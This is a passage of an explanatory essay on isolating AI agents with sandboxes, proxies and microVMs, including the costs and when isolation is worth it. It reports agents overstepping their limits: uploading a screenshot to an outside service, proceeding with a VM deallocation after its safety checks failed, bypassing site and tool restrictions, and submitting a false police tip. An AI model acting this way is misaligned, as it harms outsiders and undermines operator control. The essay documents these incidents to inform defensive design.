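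- An alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the picture. This was only a test image, but it could have been a customer's.
- The agent found a password in a customer's code. It quoted the password in its report and saved it to its long-term memory, along with a note never to use it.
- The agent had instructions to make five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine, which means shutting the machine down and releasing its hardware. After the third check, the logging service failed. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

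Mehta and Agarwal concluded that neither instructions to the model nor checks that the agent can inspect or alter could prevent such failures. They moved the tools and the generated code into a microVM for each agent and kept the reasoning loop outside. The code can no longer read the harness, and a proxy blocks requests to any destination not on an approved list. The agent could still try to upload a screenshot to an outside service, but the proxy would block the request.

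The proxy also manages credentials, more strictly than Docker's does. When a tool such as Git needs a login, it receives a handle that is useless by itself. The proxy exchanges the handle for a real credential only if the request comes from the right tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation. Each handle works once. An agent with a handle for one code repository can't use it to publish a file elsewhere on GitHub, which a list of permitted domains would allow. An injected instruction might supply the attacker's own GitHub key instead, so the proxy would also need to reject credentials it did not issue.

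This design does not rule out credential theft, because a tool can return a password as ordinary data, as happened with the customer's code. Microsoft therefore goes too far when it claims in its security documentation that the design makes such theft "structurally impossible". It is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads them, but the filter can remove only secrets it recognises.

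The agent was allowed to deallocate machines, so neither the microVM nor the proxy would have stopped it from deallocating this one. Microsoft's engineers therefore added a rule that the agent can read information without asking, but a person must approve every change. The system blocks deletions.

They consider this rule safe but crude, since it treats restarting a test machine like shutting down a critical one. They are building a separate guard that will assess each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is complete and current. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. They describe the guard as the least settled part of the design.

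Many people may share one of these agents, so the system also adjusts the agent's permissions according to who is asking. Users with view-only access to the systems can't direct the agent, and ordinary users can't change the memory that later sessions rely on. Otherwise, a user with few privileges could add something to that memory that the agent would later act on in an administrator's session.

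The agent can still inspect files, start programs and run code inside its microVM. When a system fails, the agent can investigate with nobody present and propose a repair. The security documentation describes an "Autonomous" mode in which the agent makes changes under its own identity, which is hard to reconcile with the engineers' statement that a person approves every change. In June 2026, Microsoft's network guide listed unrestricted internet access as the default, though it recommended that setting only for short tests without sensitive data. Customers should check both settings before relying on the limits the engineers describe.

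The engineers report no measurements, such as how often the agent caused harm before and after the redesign, how many requests the proxy blocked, or what share of actions still needs a person. Their account is good evidence that these failures happen without an attacker, but weaker evidence of how well the new design prevents them. After the redesign, they found two gaps, which they have since closed. The agent could perform an action blocked in one tool by using another, and an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, without anyone noticing.

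### Agents on real websites

An agent with internet access can also harm people who have no connection with its operator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites.

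The clearest example is a false police tip, because the agent needed no flaw in any boundary to submit it. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

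Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check this judgement. Even if the judgement is right, a false tip can waste a detective's time and upset a victim's family, neither of whom had any say in the test.

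*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but tests on copies of websites may not show how an agent behaves on live ones.

Other tests have affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that Prasakis cites also happened during a security test.

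A company whose product browses the web can't block all access, but it can restrict what the agent does on each site. Browsers normally use one type of request to read a page and another to submit a form, so a proxy could allow page reads and hold form submissions until a person approves them. This would probably have stopped the false tip. It would not stop all theft, because an agent can put stolen data in the address of a page it requests. PromptArmor's image formula sent out the user's figures in much the same way.

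### The objection that sandboxes give false assurance

Sandboxes arguably make operators less safe by making them overconfident, since so much harm can happen inside a sound sandbox. A company that has installed microVMs may stop reviewing the agent's work or give it wider permissions. The Docker article recommends Docker's product but acknowledges part of this risk, writing of the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines: "Hypervisor boundary makes you feel safe, but you aren't." None of the accounts discussed here measures whether operators with sandboxes take more risks, but the worry is plausible, especially when a vendor describes theft as impossible.

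A sandbox limits one class of damage, even when the model has been completely fooled. If the bakery's script is malicious, it can ruin the files in its microVM and misuse the access the company has granted, but it can't take over the host and read hundreds of other firms' ledgers.

The sandbox also makes the other controls enforceable. A list of permitted destinations is useless if a program can open a connection that bypasses the proxy, and a credential proxy can't protect credentials if the program can read the proxy's memory. Microsoft's first design had this weakness. The harness was supposed to control which credentials the agent received, but the agent could read the harness's code and arrange its own login. The agent could have interfered with stricter rules in the same harness in a similar way.

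Some evidence suggests that these boundaries hold in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automated search through records of the company's recent internal evaluations. Among the runs inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find models using configuration mistakes, but none of these cases compromised an outside system. The search could have missed something, and it covered only runs that used the sandbox software. Still, the results suggest that misconfiguration is a bigger concern for operators than a break in the boundary itself.

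Anthropic also added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The objection is a good reason to be precise about what a sandbox protects, but it doesn't justify going without one. An operator who lets an agent delete records because it now runs in a microVM has made a mistake, since the microVM doesn't protect the database that holds them. Removing the microVM would leave the database just as exposed and would expose the host too.

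## When is a sandbox not worth its cost?

Isolating an agent adds waiting time, memory use and setup work, and it slows programs down. The size of these effects depends heavily on what the agent does. Some delays that people blame on sandboxes have other causes, such as loading large software packages.

### Start-up time

The best-known figures for microVMs date from 2020, when Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could boot a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MiB of extra memory for each one. Those figures are for a nearly bare virtual machine, and a user also has to wait for the container and the program inside it to start.

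Choosing a microVM over a container adds less than two seconds to startup, based on measurements in two recent papers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed the full start of a container with its files already on the machine. Docker took 0.57 seconds and Firecracker, which uses a microVM, took 2.4. These figures average only five runs on one server, and the paper presents a competing system, Edera. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) found Firecracker faster, at about 0.1 seconds compared with 0.3 for Docker. Its Firecracker figure is close to the one from 2020, so it may also leave out the time to start the container. *Sandlock* presents a competing system too, which restricts ordinary Linux processes and starts a command in about 6 milliseconds.

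Software packages can add much more time. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), starting a container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds, 15 of them spent downloading and unpacking a layer with three Python libraries. Even with the libraries already on the machine, importing one of them took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, or 1.0 to 2.8 seconds if the operator had compiled the Python files in advance. Restoring a snapshot taken after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. For the bakery's script, loading pandas could therefore take longer than starting a microVM.

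A snapshot helps only if it contains the right packages, which are hard to predict. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8% of 6,833 sessions. Their system keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one that should get each script running soonest. An operator who blocks network access, as the minimum specification for an interpreter requires, has to choose the packages in advance anyway.

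Coding agents wait longest for setup because their images are so large. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 144 software engineering tasks in containers and found that setup took 31% to 48% of the total time, not counting downloads. Most of the setup time was spent changing the recorded owner of every file in images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. This step supports user namespaces, so isolation does cause the delay, but the delay grows with the size of the image. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trained coding agents without containers and cut the average preparation time from 88.9 seconds to 23.6, but it gave up the container's own namespaces and control groups.

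### A short call and an hour-long task

If a sandbox takes s seconds to start and then works for w seconds, start-up accounts for s / (s + w) of the total time. Zheng and colleagues found that reading or editing a file took an agent less than half a second, while shell commands averaged four to six seconds. The table combines these durations with the start-up times from *Goldilocks Isolation*. The last row assumes the hour of work includes 200 tool calls.

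| Work | Start-up share with a container (0.57 s) | Start-up share with a Firecracker microVM (2.42 s) |
|---|---|---|
| One half-second file read | 53% | 83% |
| One five-second command | 10% | 33% |
| One hour of work in a single sandbox | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| One hour of work, with a new sandbox for each of 200 calls | 3% (about 2 minutes) | 12% (about 8 minutes) |

Starting a new microVM for every file read would make an agent feel slow. Keeping one microVM for the whole hour adds less than three seconds, while starting a new container for each of the 200 calls adds nearly two minutes. How long the operator keeps a sandbox therefore affects the delay more here than whether it is a microVM or a container. The operator can often hide the remaining delay by starting the sandbox while the model is still writing its first tool call.

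### Memory, slowdown and the bill

Firecracker's 5 MiB of memory is tiny compared with what an agent's own software uses. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the Claude Code program needed about 185 MB when mostly idle, and some tasks briefly needed 2 to 4 GB.

A microVM wastes memory mainly by duplicating data. Its guest kernel caches recently used files that the host may also be caching, and it doesn't normally return free memory to the host. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that runs sandboxes for training DeepSeek's agents. The service has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Neither number is a hard limit, and the two kinds of sandbox do different work, so a microVM doesn't necessarily use four times as much memory as a container. In a test, letting microVMs share one cached copy of their files cut peak memory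 use by 40%.

DeepSeek also protects its machines in a cheaper way, by running many containers inside one ordinary virtual machine so that a kernel bug in a container doesn't expose the physical host. The precaution seems sensible, since one agent crashed a kernel just by searching every file from the root folder. However, containers in the same virtual machine still share a kernel, so the arrangement protects the host better than it protects customers from one another.

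Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on how often it needs the operating system. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers (which puts containers in microVMs) were equally fast at checking prime numbers. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because the test setup made poor use of its processors. With a web server, which constantly handles network traffic, gVisor took about 15 times as long as Docker. gVisor and Kata were also much slower than Docker at compiling a Linux kernel, which is closer to what coding agents do. The bakery's script reads one file and then calculates, so it should lose little speed in gVisor or Kata.

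WebAssembly starts quickly if the operator compiles the module to machine code in advance. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026) found that this made cold starts eight times faster, although ordinary programs ran about 1.5 times as fast as WebAssembly ones. *Lumos* (2025) found that, once running, precompiled modules took at most 1.1 times as long as containers, but interpreted modules could take up to 55 times as long. *Roadrunner* (2025) found that functions using the host's files through WASI ran more slowly than without WebAssembly. Most of these tests used small functions, and *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) found that WebAssembly's start-up time depends more on the complexity of the code than Firecracker's does, so an accountant's Python interpreter with pandas would probably start more slowly than the table suggests.

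The start-up and speed figures from January 2025 come from *Goldilocks Isolation*, and those from May 2026 are Wang and Zheng's approximations. The WebAssembly start-up and memory figures come from *WASP* (2026), a framework for running small programs.

| Technology | Start-up | Memory | Speed once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 0.57 s for a full start (January 2025); about 0.3 s (May 2026) | At least 3,200 on one DeepSeek machine (2026) | Baseline for the other rows |
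| gVisor | 0.68 s for a full start (January 2025); about 0.2 s (May 2026) | Not measured in these tests | Equal on prime numbers; about 15 times slower for a web server (January 2025) |
| MicroVM | 1.9 s with Kata and 2.4 s with Firecracker (January 2025); about 0.1 s with Firecracker (May 2026) | At least 800 on one DeepSeek machine (2026) | Kata equal on prime numbers; Firecracker half as fast in a poor configuration (January 2025) |
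| WebAssembly, precompiled | 6 to 14 ms for a Fibonacci program (July 2026) | Tens of megabytes, against 1.8 for an ordinary program (July 2026) | Up to 1.1 times a container's latency (October 2025) |

Renting the machines costs more than any of these overheads. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The sandboxes' processors and memory accounted for 16%, 34% and 74% of the total cost, depending on the model. That share is likely to rise as models get cheaper. Among models that reached a certain score on an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for those released in November 2025 to $0.11 for those released in July 2026.

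These percentages overstate the price of isolation, because the commands have to run on some computer and the operator would pay for most of that capacity even without a boundary. Much of it sits idle while the model generates its next response. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Li and colleagues completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work on the same hardware by lending idle capacity to other sandboxes. An operator will probably save more this way than by choosing a weaker boundary.

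### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

In November 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which gives each container its own kernel in a microVM. The feature costs nothing extra, according to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Customers still pay for the rented machine and any management service they use with it.

Renting the machine used to be the expensive part of running a microVM sandbox on AWS. An ordinary AWS instance is itself a virtual machine, and The Stack reports that customers who wanted Kata's microVMs on Amazon's Kubernetes service had to rent a whole physical server. Nitro Sandboxes run beside the customer's instance instead of inside it, and the same hypervisor separates them. AWS claims this gives near-native speed. Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the feature because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That is a good reason to trust the hypervisor, but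 less of a reason to trust the new software that creates and manages the sandboxes.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three drawbacks from AWS's documentation. The sandboxes can't use a graphics processor directly. A machine can run at most five of them per virtual CPU. And on instances with simultaneous multithreading, where two programs can share a processor core, customers get only half the computing power.

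The limit of five sandboxes per virtual CPU would not trouble most operators. A machine with 16 virtual CPUs could hold 80 sandboxes, and DeepSeek's 800 microVMs come to only about four per core on an average-sized machine. The loss of computing power is more serious. A company whose scripts keep the processors busy might need twice as many machines, doubling that part of its bill. The loss would matter much less for an accounting assistant that spends most of its time waiting for the model.

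Other cloud companies sell ready-made isolation. InfoQ (2026) reports that Azure runs agents' code in microVMs, Google offers gVisor, and Cloudflare uses containers. According to InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026), Azure's newer service starts in under a second because Microsoft keeps a pool of microVMs ready.

Strong isolation is therefore no longer too expensive for most agents that run ordinary programs in the cloud. It may still be too expensive for jobs that need graphics processors, programs that use all the computing power they can get, and services that pack thousands of sandboxes onto each machine. The hosting bill was never the only objection, though, because somebody also has to set up the sandbox and work with it every day.

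### Why developers go without

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Only four of the 33 current and former users said that the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine down. Eight had trouble with network connections, such as opening a test website that was running inside the sandbox. Another eight disliked having to set up their tools, settings and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties.

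Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. Nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort, as did six of the seven people who had stopped using one. Only four of the 35 had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. So for many of these people, better defaults might encourage sandbox use more than faster microVMs would.

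The survey can't show how common sandboxes are among developers in general. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the true rate to be lower. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the person who wrote them was planning to build a sandbox.

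The figure could also be too low because of how people understood the question. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox also said their coding agent's built-in one was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, nearly half of the agent users were using some kind of sandbox.

### The case for leaving the sandbox out

An operator can reasonably leave out a dedicated sandbox if the agent meets five conditions:

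- Its tools are fixed, and each one does a narrow job.
- It runs no code, including code that a tool builds from the model's text.
- It has one user, whom the operator trusts.
- It reads nothing that an outsider could have written.
- Someone can undo anything it does.

Suppose the software company's office manager has an agent that moves meetings between three rooms. It reads a calendar that only the manager can edit, and the manager can reverse any change. The likely harm is that the model books the wrong room. The company could pay to set up and maintain a microVM, but that wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the booking tool would still have to work from inside the microVM.

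An unnecessary sandbox can also add risk, because the software that starts it and moves files in and out can have flaws. Semantic Kernel's download helper did, and an agent without a sandbox would not have needed that helper.

The first two conditions matter most for this decision because they determine whether a sandbox has anything to contain. The other three affect how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. An agent that fails all three can still gain little from a sandbox if every harmful action goes through a tool the operator deliberately gave it.

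Wang and Zheng write that prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. They argue that one sandbox can't remove that combination because a legitimate task often needs all three. They propose splitting the task into stages with different restrictions, so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access.

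### The case for isolating every agent

Prasakis disagrees, arguing that AI agents are untrusted components and therefore belong in a sandbox. On this view, the five conditions an operator relies on can change without anyone reviewing the decision to go without a sandbox.

An agent's tools and inputs can change after the decision to run it without a sandbox. A developer may add a small Python tool to the room-booking agent for producing charts, without knowing that the agent has no sandbox because it used to run no code. An outside tool server can also add tools after approval, a gap that Microsoft had to close in its Azure SRE Agent. If the office manager lets clients put requests in the calendar, the agent starts reading strangers' text even though nobody has changed its code.

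Wang and Zheng add that agents generate their behaviour as they go, so an operator can't list the safe actions in advance. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same programming task three times. The runs took between 222 and 402 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

This is good evidence about agents that run commands, but much weaker evidence about the room-booking agent, which has three fixed tools. It may choose the wrong room or call its tools in an odd order, but it can't write a new program. The argument about change is harder to answer, because it applies to the room-booking agent too.

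### Facts and acceptable risk

The two sides disagree about how much isolation costs and how often an agent gains a risky tool or source of text without anyone reconsidering its isolation. Evidence could settle both questions. The measurements above have considerably narrowed the disagreement about cost, at least for cloud services. None of the studies discussed here measures how often agents change this way, but a company could get a rough answer for itself by comparing its agents' current tools and inputs with those in their original designs.

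Even if both sides agreed on those numbers, they could disagree about which risks are acceptable. Suppose an unsandboxed agent has a 1% chance each year of acquiring a code tool that nobody notices. One company may accept that risk to avoid maintaining a sandbox, while another may refuse because a single compromise could expose every customer's ledger. The answer also depends on who would be harmed. The software company saves the money, but the bakery, which had no say in the decision, would lose its data. The Five Eyes agencies favour caution, advising companies to isolate agents "where possible", but they don't say how expensive isolation must be to count as impossible.

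A company can manage much of the risk from later changes to its agents without isolating all of them. It can record why each agent has no sandbox and set its deployment system to block any new tool or data source until someone has reviewed that record. The agent must not be able to alter this check. The check will still miss some changes, such as a trusted calendar gradually filling with text from strangers. If the company can't keep these records up to date, it should isolate its agents by default.

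### Four agents

The table applies these conditions to four common agents. "No" means the agent doesn't need a dedicated sandbox, though it still needs the ordinary protections that any server program needs.

| Agent | Dedicated sandbox? | Strength that suffices | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document search | No | An ordinary server process with read-only access | A tool that runs code or browses the web, or one that opens files from outsiders |
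| Fixed-tool refund assistant | No | An ordinary server process, with limits enforced by the payment system | A tool that runs code, or one that opens customers' attachments |
| Coding agent on a developer's laptop | Yes | Operating-system restrictions for supervised work on trusted code; a microVM otherwise | Removing the agent's ability to run commands |
| Hosted data analyst | Yes | gVisor or a microVM for each session | Replacing generated code with a few fixed calculations, or running it in the user's browser |

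**The document search** lets the software company's employees ask questions about internal documents. It doesn't meet all five conditions, because it has many users and some documents, such as suppliers' contracts, come from outside. An instruction hidden in a contract could make the search give a false answer, and a sandbox would not prevent that. The search needs to check each employee's permissions, and the page that shows the answers should not load images from outside addresses, because an injected instruction could use an image request to send data out. If the search later has to open files that outsiders upload, the program that reads them should run in a sandbox, because a malicious file could exploit a bug in that program.

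**The refund assistant** serves the public and can give away money, so it fails the last three conditions. Like the airline agent, it needs limits enforced by the payment system, not a dedicated sandbox. Before ruling out a sandbox, the operator should read each tool's code, because a tool that seems to perform a fixed function may run the model's text as code, as Semantic Kernel's hotel search did. If the company adds a script to calculate unusual refunds and the model writes any part of it, the assistant needs the same isolation as any other code interpreter.

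A sandbox is much easier to justify for the coding agent. It runs commands on a machine that holds the developer's keys and private files, and it regularly downloads packages written by strangers. A single command could delete a folder or run a malicious installation script.

For a developer who watches the agent and works on familiar code, operating-system restrictions are often enough if they keep the agent out of the rest of the home folder and limit its network access. Wang and Zheng's tool adds about 5 milliseconds to each command, which a developer would hardly notice even at dozens of commands a minute. It can allow network access during an installation step and cut it off before the tests begin. It can also hold the agent's file changes until the developer accepts or discards them. Like other operating-system restrictions, it does not protect against kernel bugs such as Copy Fail.

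A microVM is the better choice when the agent works unattended or on code from strangers. The start-up delay hardly matters if the microVM stays open for the whole task, but the practical barriers in the survey remain. Prasakis compared five local microVM products, including their own, on 23 features related to those barriers. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes had 19, and the other three had 12. On a Mac, these microVMs run Linux, so a developer can't use them to test a Mac application. The agent can also still damage the project folder that the developer shares with it.

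A coding agent would not need a sandbox if it could only suggest changes and the developer ran every command. Most of the risk would then move to the developer, who might run a harmful suggestion without reading it, and the agent would be much less useful.

**The hosted data analyst** is the accounting assistant itself, and it must meet the whole minimum specification for an interpreter. gVisor is a reasonable choice for scripts that mostly calculate. A microVM suits programs that need more of Linux's features, and the software company should keep it running for the whole session so that the accountant waits for start-up only once.

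If some analyses need a graphics processor, Nitro Sandboxes won't work. The company would have to use a microVM monitor that supports one, such as Cloud Hypervisor, or send those jobs to separate machines that serve one customer at a time. The extra expense could make the feature unprofitable, which would be a reason to drop the feature rather than run it without isolation.

The company could do without the sandbox if it replaced the code interpreter with fixed functions for adding up expenses and matching payments. It could also keep generated code off its servers by running the scripts in the accountant's browser with Pyodide, though the browser would then be the sandbox. With either change, the company would still have to check which client's ledger each request may open.
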